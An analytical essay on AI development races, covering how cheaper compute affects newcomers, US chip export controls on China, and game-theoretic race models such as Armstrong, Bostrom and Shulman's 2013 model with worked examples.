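*Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom as claiming that better hardware helps small projects, which are less likely to be careful, compete with larger ones. Hundreds of projects, rather than a few, could try to build advanced AI if the computer it needs became affordable to a university department and not only to a government. But the best-funded developers can buy cheaper chips too, so small projects may not become more competitive.

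### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance p of an AI model as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement has two results. A given level of performance costs less, which lets more developers reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but someone who still had $1,000 in 2021 could train a better one.

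Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on a training run. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the same money buys 4.2 times as much useful computation after one year and 17.6 times as much after two. After two years, a newcomer could therefore match the original model for $1 billion / 17.6, or about $57 million. The table compares this falling cost with the leader's progress, first on a fixed budget and then with spending that grows 3.5-fold a year, the recent rate.

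| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | Leader's effective compute, fixed budget | Leader's effective compute, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $238 million | 4.2 | 14.7 |
| 2 | $57 million | 17.6 | 216 |
| 3 | $13 million | 74 | 3,200 |

Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in cost. Better hardware alone would reduce the $1 billion to $510 million in two years, and better algorithms alone to $111 million. Newcomers benefit from better algorithms only if they learn about them, and leading developers have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Some of the largest companies also design their own chips, which probably cost them less than outsiders pay.

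If both budgets stay fixed, a developer with 1/k of the leader's budget lags by ln k / ln 4.2 years, so the newcomer with $57 million is always two years behind. If both budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, the lag is ln k / ln 14.7 years, or about 13 months for the same newcomer. If only the leader's budget grows, the newcomer falls five and a half months further behind every year.

Faster hardware progress shortens the newcomer's lag. If chips improved 2.8-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold and both budgets stayed fixed, the newcomer would be 16 months behind instead of 24. The leader would still have 17.6 times as much compute as the newcomer, but it would have less time before someone else could build the same thing. Bostrom's worry is therefore justified if the leader wants to use that time for safety work.

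A sudden jump would level the field much more. Suppose nanocomputers made computing 7,000 times cheaper for everyone on the same day. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget could then buy seven times as much compute as the leader could the day before. If dangerous AI needed less compute than that, the leader and many others could become able to build it at the same time. The claim that cheaper hardware levels the field is therefore more convincing for the breakthrough that Anissimov imagined than for chips that improve by 40% a year. Even then, the richest buyers would probably get the first nanocomputers.

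Newcomers can also catch up when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on the task brings almost no benefit. But in contests where only rank matters, such as automated share trading, a tiny advantage can be very profitable. Leaders may also keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, for example by building their AI into products that people already use.

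Some abilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon, would make a model dangerous even if much better models existed. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to encounter most such abilities first, which would give companies and governments some time to prepare before access spreads. A leader's stronger model might find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Defense may be harder in biology, because even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

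### What leaders spend and what newcomers get

The hardware cost of leading clusters, about $7 billion for xAI's Colossus, has risen much faster than chips have improved. Five large technology companies made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 and expected to make 75% more in 2026, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). If they spend the same share on chips in both years, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing in 2026, they can buy about 2.5 times as much computing as in 2025, while a newcomer with a fixed budget can buy 1.4 times as much.

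Computing power has therefore stayed concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic alone used perhaps 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

People who only want to use AI have gained much more. The price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Newcomers can also avoid training costs altogether by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall.

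80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's best models are about six and a half months behind America's across dozens of tests. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so this estimate and Epoch AI's four-month one probably cover many of the same systems. The difference between them gives some idea of how rough both figures are.

Either lag is surprisingly short, given that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries' effective compute grows 14.7-fold a year, a 16-fold gap should give a lead of ln 16 / ln 14.7 = 1.03 years. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, similarly estimated that the compute gap would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover roughly half of this through distillation,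 which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. How much distillation contributes is uncertain, since Chinese engineers may also have found more efficient methods of their own.

So newcomers seem to have gained more from other developers' models and methods than from cheaper chips. The Chinese newcomers include the large companies ByteDance and Alibaba as well as the startup DeepSeek, which had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

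Less evidence supports Bostrom's view that small projects are less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the richest developers, and both paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns, so money evidently doesn't prevent problems. These companies were able to pause, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them or stop someone from removing the safeguards. The risk from newcomers may depend less on their size than on whether anyone can still control their models after release.

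### Controls on chips for China

Since 2022, the US government has tried to control who gets the best hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences to export advanced AI chips to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls also cover chipmaking equipment and technical support. The controls are meant to slow China's development of AI, especially for military use, and to keep American companies ahead.

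The rules have changed often. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the main steps, and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* covers Nvidia's H20 chip.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to catch chips designed to fall just below them, and extended the rules to Chinese companies' operations abroad |
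| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide |
| April 2025 | Halted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to meet the earlier limits |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 exports again |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25% of the proceeds |
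| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in other countries |

Few chips seem to have reached China under the 2026 licences. Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). About 31% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as having alleged links to China's military, based on figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But the released records mark the orders as "not shipped", according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). A Commerce official said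 in July that deliveries had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Chinese companies have obtained much more computing power by renting it. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it wasn't explicit about whether this included data centres elsewhere that rented their chips to Chinese customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

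*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that rented chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a similar figure of 1 million rented chips in 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If all the 879,000 licensed chips had arrived, they would have added roughly a quarter to the compute available for advanced training, by ChinaTalk's figures.

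Smugglers have supplied an unknown number of chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used trade and corporate records to identify likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. But he told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed it was happening, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

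#### The rental rule

In August 2026, a US agency was examining how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the practice as legal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted it on 19 November.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which accounts for both a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it uses. This is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take about 52 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, so a Chinese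 developer can't train a leading model below the limit.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. Foreign factories will find it harder to make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing some shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu.

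BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. This disagreement could matter to data centres that rented to Chinese customers in good faith.

The new rule also has gaps. It doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what videos or products to show people. DayOne, which runs the two largest rental sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. A broad reading of the exemption could leave much of DayOne's business outside the rule. Inspectors may also struggle to tell whether a chip is ranking videos or training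 a language model.

### The effect on the gap

Chinese laboratories have responded to the shortage of chips by using each one more efficiently. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for a model that rivalled the best American ones and that it claimed to have trained for $6 million. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* concludes that U.S. export controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and links them to a shift toward efficient models and better software.

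The shortage still hurts Chinese laboratories. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that their researchers have less freedom to try new ideas, which makes it harder to attract people from American companies. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra power is of little use without enough chips and memory. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* relays a report that several Chinese laboratories are lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more. It also reports that Huawei now plans to have its next AI chip ready in early 2027, three quarters earlier than it had intended.

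It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings analysis arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. It also cites a review that found no substantial evidence that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. Efficiency gains probably offset some of the lost compute, but Chinese companies' heavy use of rented American chips is strong evidence that they still want more compute.

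Forecasts of the new rule's effect depend mainly on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, blocking each additional tenth of China's rented compute delays the growth of its advanced training compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to block about half of China's rented compute.

A six-month delay in compute sets AI models back by less than six months. Suppose China's compute triples each year, as the world's total did in 2025. A six-month delay then cuts its compute by a factor of 1.73. If effective compute grows 14.7-fold a year, that sets its models back by ln 1.73 / ln 14.7 = 0.20 years, or about two and a half months. If better algorithms also depend on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed, the setback could grow to about four months. Distillation might reduce the setback.

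*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares two policies over a longer period. In the first, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the installed compute in the United States as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese companies.

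| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow supervised rentals | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Enforce strict controls | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

The most serious objection to the controls is that they cause China to build its own chip industry. Huang has long argued that they give the Chinese market to Huawei, and that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Suppose he is completely right, and Chinese chipmaking grows quickly under strict controls and slowly without them. By Rhodium Group's figures, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold either way, and strict controls would still produce a larger gap in 2027. But under strict controls the United States would lose years of sales, and China would have a stronger chip industry for the 2030s.

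Huang is probably only partly right. Rhodium Group expects the Chinese government to keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy shifts between the two approaches. If China intends to build its own chips anyway, selling it more American chips gives its AI companies extra compute in the meantime but does little to keep the country dependent on them.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. The controls are therefore better suited to delaying a new capability than to containing one that has spread.

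### Using a lead for safety

Some people support the controls because they want AI development to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible.

If American developers are six and a half months ahead and strict controls double the compute gap, their lead grows by ln 2 / ln 14.7 = 0.26 years, or about three months, by the formula above. They could then spend eight months on safety work and still finish ahead, which the original lead would not have allowed. This benefit is substantial, and the controls don't require China's agreement.

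The developers would still have to use the time for safety. A lead over China does little to help an American company slow down if its closest competitor is also American, because whichever company slows down first may lose its customers to the other. American companies would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

Qian doubts that they would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. In Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead before slowing down how large it needed to be, and none had a clear answer. Evaluations had consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, but people still pointed to China's engineers, electricity or data as signs that it was about to win. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". People who hold that view would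 try to protect an extra three months of lead rather than use it to slow down.

Controls can also make rivalry worse. They may convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to hold China back, which would make them less likely to trust an American offer to slow down together. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese labs might try harder to steal American models if they have less compute to train their own. A chip shortage could also reduce safety work in China, because safety researchers would have to compete with product teams for chips.

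Rhodium Group traces much of the disagreement over export controls to different expectations about AI that can build its own successors. If the first country to have such AI gains a decisive lead, being a few months ahead could matter more than a decade of chip sales, but that is also when the leader would be most tempted to use those months to go faster. If the effects are gradual, the advantage from the controls might disappear before anyone used it, and China would still have its new chip factories.

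## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

Whether a developer spends its lead on safety depends partly on how much it would lose if a rival finished first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this choice. In this model, teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. Surprisingly, they may take more risks when they know more about each other.

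### How the race works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

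Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If both choose complete safety, A wins 0.5 to 0.2. B can win instead by choosing a safety level below 0.7, but its AI would then have more than a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully safe rival by taking enough risks. If µ is 10, two teams differ in capability by 3.3 points on average, and the weaker one usually can't catch a fully safe rival even by dropping all precautions.

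### Why every team cuts safety

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that can be bad for everyone even though no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take five teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, none of which knows any team's capability, including its own. If all of them choose complete safety, each has a 20% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.2. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 25% and its expected payoff to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Its best choice is a safety level of 0.7, which gives it a 35% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.245.

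The other teams have the same incentive. Once all five are at a safety level of 0.7, each does best by dropping to 0.55, and once all are there, by dropping to 0.475. Their choices eventually settle at 0.4, where the chance of disaster is 60% and each team's expected payoff is only 0.08. All five would be better off returning to complete safety together, but a team that did so alone would win about 3% of the time.

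The general formula comes from working out what a team gains and loses by lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes who wins only if the team's score was less than ε behind its best rival's. The team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, so the chance of this is ε/µ. Winning gives the team an expected payoff of s, while a rival's win gives it (1 − e)s, so winning is worth es more. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/µ.

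The cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Each team wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is at least 1, teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, while a small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by the same amount. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk because each team minds less if a rival wins.

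With only two teams and the same values of e and µ, both teams choose complete safety under the formula. The chance of disaster is then zero, but only because the model assumes that precautions can remove all the risk. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, it would win about 55% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.49.

### When teams know their capabilities

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. In equilibrium it chooses

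s = x/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1,

or complete safety if x is at least k. Strong teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway. The strongest team always wins, and the chance of disaster, averaged over the capabilities it might have, is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is less than k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. To win, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up's expected payoff is slightly less than s − Δ if it wins the race and (1 − e)s if it loses. The runner-up has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. For example, with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and takes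 a 70% risk of disaster.

The average lead gets smaller as the number of teams grows. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is less than e.

If µ is larger, the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), because a leader can't choose more than complete safety.

The table shows the chance of disaster with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
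|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If e is 0.5, µ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too, which is less likely with five teams.

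This exception is small and disappears as more teams enter. With the same values, the risk is lowest with four teams, at 3.1%, and rises to 6.4% with six and 12.5% with seven. If the teams also knew each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 12% with two teams to 27% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

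### Whether ignorance makes a race safer

In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability. A team that doesn't know its own strength can't limit its risk-taking to the cases where it would help most. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

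Learning about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. With two teams, and both enmity (e) and the importance of capability (µ) at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are public. Secrecy is safer when capability matters more. With an enmity of 1, raising µ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 8% to 2% when capabilities are private, but only from 23% to 12% when they are public. This is because the winner is dangerous in the private case only if every team is weak, which becomes rare as µ grows, while in the public case a close runner-up is enough to make the winner dangerous.

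This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two countries. The chance that a country wins is

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive a small lead is. They found that public information is riskier than private information only when m is high. In one of their examples, the change comes at m = 6, where a country with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When luck matters more, a small cut in safety gains less, so close competitors have less reason to cut corners.

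Cold War history has examples of both effects. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme in the late 1950s, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Better information might have slowed that race. But the Soviet Union's public success in launching the satellite Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to speed up its own delayed satellite project. These cases make both effects plausible but can't show which is more common.

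The advantage of not knowing one's own capability is harder to believe. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that a company might invest much more in safety if its leaders came to think their work could soon cause a catastrophe. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra models after seeing early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. In the 2013 model, a team that discovers it is highly capable learns that it will probably win, but learns nothing new about how dangerous its AI might be.

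Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy could interfere with building trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied a race in which two firms can respond to each other over time, and found that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A firm is safer slowing down if it would soon notice a rival speeding up. The 2013 result is therefore weak grounds for recommending secrecy about AI capabilities, especially where developers could cooperate.

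### How hardware might fit into the model

The model has no variable for hardware. Applying it to cheap chips requires deciding which of n, µ and e the chips would change. Armstrong and colleagues did not propose any of the interpretations below.

If cheap computing lets more teams compete, n, the number of teams in the model, goes up. This simplest reading supports Bostrom's worry about small projects. But newcomers have so far received much of their help from other developers' models and methods, so cheap chips may add fewer teams than you would expect from their price.

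Hardware could also change the gaps in capability between teams. If everyone can buy about the same amount of compute, the range of capabilities may narrow, which lowers µ. If a few companies or countries have far more compute than others, the range widens and µ rises. The table shows how these changes would affect the chance of disaster when e = 1.

| Change | n | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
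|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| More teams | 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Narrower gaps | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Wider gaps | 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| More teams and narrower gaps | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| More teams and wider gaps | 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

When teams know at least their own capabilities, doubling µ roughly cancels the effect of going from two teams to five. Cheap chips could therefore bring in new competitors without making the race much more dangerous, provided the richest developers pulled far enough ahead.

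But µ describes the range from which every team draws its capability at random, and a country known to have much more compute is not making a random draw. The formula s = Δ/e fits that case better. At an enmity of 1, doubling a known lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. This supports the idea that chip controls could allow more time for safety. If the controls also made the rivalry more bitter, part of that benefit would disappear, and all of it would disappear if enmity grew by the same proportion as the lead.

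The model also assumes that leaders use any spare lead for safety, since they gain nothing extra by winning by a larger margin. Real companies can earn more by being further ahead, and governments may never feel far enough ahead to be secure. A lead might therefore improve safety less than the formula predicts.

µ can also be read as depending on how much speed a team gains by skipping safety precautions, because the model measures capability in units of that gain. µ falls if the gain grows and rises if it shrinks. If cheap computing makes brute-force development much faster than safety-engineered development, it lowers µ. If it halves the slowdown from precautions, for instance by making it cheaper to monitor a model's reasoning, it doubles µ. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines µ, but suggested directing research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings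 little advantage. Compute that mainly reduced the slowdown from precautions would also raise µ.

None of these interpretations covers the claim about timing. In the model, one team always builds the AI, and the danger is the same whether that happens in 2030 or 2130. If cheap chips left less time for safety research, the model would not capture that effect.

### One winner

The assumption of a single winner fits a race to build an AI so powerful that no one can compete with it. It fits today's market less well, because several developers release similar models within months of each other and share the customers. One reader of the paper suggested that with 1,000 teams, several would probably finish at about the same time, possibly producing many AIs with different goals. Another replied that it is very hard to predict whether people would be better or worse off in that case.

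The runner-up may also do quite well. Some readers compared the model to the race for nuclear weapons, and others replied that coming second in a nuclear race isn't so bad. The model can represent this with a low e, which makes the race safer. But e is the same whichever team wins, so the model can't represent a team that fears one rival more than another.

Losing teams can also be dangerous, for example by testing their own systems before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that both countries' precautions affect the chance of disaster. If both countries' precautions count equally, neither country knows its own capability or its rival's, luck plays no part, and e is 1 and µ is 2, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%. The winner still loses its whole prize in a disaster, but its precautions now reduce the risk by only half as much, so it has less reason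 to take them. Assuming that only the winner is dangerous can therefore make the race look safer than it is.

### One move and no passage of time

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once. The steps from complete safety down to 0.4 in the example above explain how teams might reach the equilibrium, but they are not part of the model. Real developers see what their rivals release, suffer accidents and change their plans. As one reader noted, if teams chose over several rounds, each choice would also reveal something about what they knew.

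*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds. In each round, every team works either safely or unsafely, and the teams share the income from their current products in proportion to their speed. An unsafe team may be exposed, and if it is, customers refuse its products and it earns nothing that round. This addresses another objection from readers, that developers also make money from less advanced systems during the race.

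Experiments can test whether people behave as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

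The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to make them less careful, but this result was weaker. When both players had just played safely, the effect of a player's position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

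These findings fit the idea that competitors lead each other to be less careful. The 2013 model also predicts that a runner-up will be less careful than a leader when capabilities are public. But Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test these patterns, and an unsafe player in their experiment put only itself at risk. People might be more careful, or more afraid of their rivals, if one player's mistake could ruin everyone.

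Time can also help teams avoid the bad equilibrium. If they interact repeatedly, a team can promise to go slowly as long as its rival does and speed up if the rival breaks the agreement. In a race with only one move, teams have no later round in which to respond. The 2013 paper allows for agreements that would move teams away from the Nash equilibrium, but its formulas don't give the conditions under which such an agreement would last.

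### Safety that always costs speed

In the model, every precaution lowers a team's score and none makes the AI more useful. Some readers objected that this ignores reputation. Car makers fit airbags and bumpers because customers want them, and a company known for accidents or security failures loses business. Others replied that companies can protect their reputations by hiding problems, as the Soviet government tried to do after the Chernobyl disaster.

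The payoffs in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* can show how much it would matter if customers found out about unsafe work. Suppose a team that works unsafely is 1.5 times as fast as a rival that works safely. It gets 60% of the market, instead of the 50% it would get by working safely, but it gets nothing if customers find out. If the chance of that is more than one in six, the team earns less on average from its current products than it would by working safely. It might still cut corners if winning the whole race was worth far more than those earnings.

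Some safety work also makes products better, so developers have good reasons to do it even in a race. Training on human feedback made GPT-3 more useful as well as better behaved, and software that attackers can easily take over is not much use to anyone. The model applies to the remaining precautions, such as delaying a release to look for harmful goals that customers would never notice. These are also the precautions that matter most if the main danger is a single irreversible disaster, because a company couldn't learn from the damage to its reputation afterwards.

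The model also assumes that teams know exactly how safe their precautions make them. One reader worried that a company might let its researchers work without safeguards because it trusted a separate emergency team to cut the power remotely. That company could believe its safety level was 0.9 when it was really 0.4, so the chance of disaster if it won would be 60% instead of the 10% it expected. Cheap computing would make such mistakes more likely if it led developers to build systems they understood less well.

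## Race models that include time, cost and computing power

The 2013 model gives each team a random capability, so it can't show directly what cheaper chips would do. In later models, developers buy compute, earn money during the race, or choose how fast to go, so we can ask what each model predicts if the price of compute falls tenfold. That would take about seven years if chips kept improving by 40% a year.

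### Dividing compute between safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the price of compute directly into a race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Its performance p and safety s are

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. θ measures the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer spends more on safety.

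A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The variable s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses. The winner gets the prize only if nobody causes a disaster, and if someone does, every developer may also suffer an additional loss.

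Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If developers buy k times as much compute for both safety and performance, the extra safety work multiplies s by k^α, but the extra performance divides it by k^(θβ). More compute therefore makes the race less safe when θ is greater than α/β.

Take two identical developers competing for a prize of $1 billion, with no extra cost from a disaster. α and β are both 0.5, so four times the compute doubles performance. In equilibrium, the last dollar a developer spends on either purpose adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. As a share of the prize, each developer then spends

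αS/(2(1 + s)) on safety and βS(1/4 − θ/(2(1 + s))) on performance,

where S is the chance that neither causes a disaster. Suppose each starts with a 10% chance of causing one, so S is 81%. If θ is 1, each spends about $20 million on safety and $81 million on performance.

When compute becomes ten times cheaper, each developer spends as much as before and buys ten times as much compute. Both systems perform about 3.2 times as well, each developer still wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is still 19%. The table shows the results for other values of θ, with A adjusted so that the chance of disaster always starts at 19%.

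| θ | Increase in safety compute | Increase in performance compute | Chance of disaster after the price falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4-fold | 11-fold | 13% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold | 19% |
| 1.5 | 12-fold | 8-fold | 25% |

In the last row, developers raise safety spending from 22% to 30% of their budgets but still end up less safe. The share of a company's budget spent on safety may therefore be a poor indicator of how safe its systems are.

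The result also depends on who gets the cheap compute. If θ is 1 and only one developer gets the tenfold price cut, that developer wins 74% of the time. Its chance of causing a disaster falls from 10% to 8%, but its rival cuts corners, and the rival's chance rises to 11.5%. The overall risk hardly changes, at 18.4%.

Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk of disaster close to zero, provided a disaster is worse for developers than losing the prize. The favoured developer can then win easily and spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy, however, can increase the risk. Helping the developer that fears disasters more is not always safer, because its less cautious rival may respond by taking more risks.

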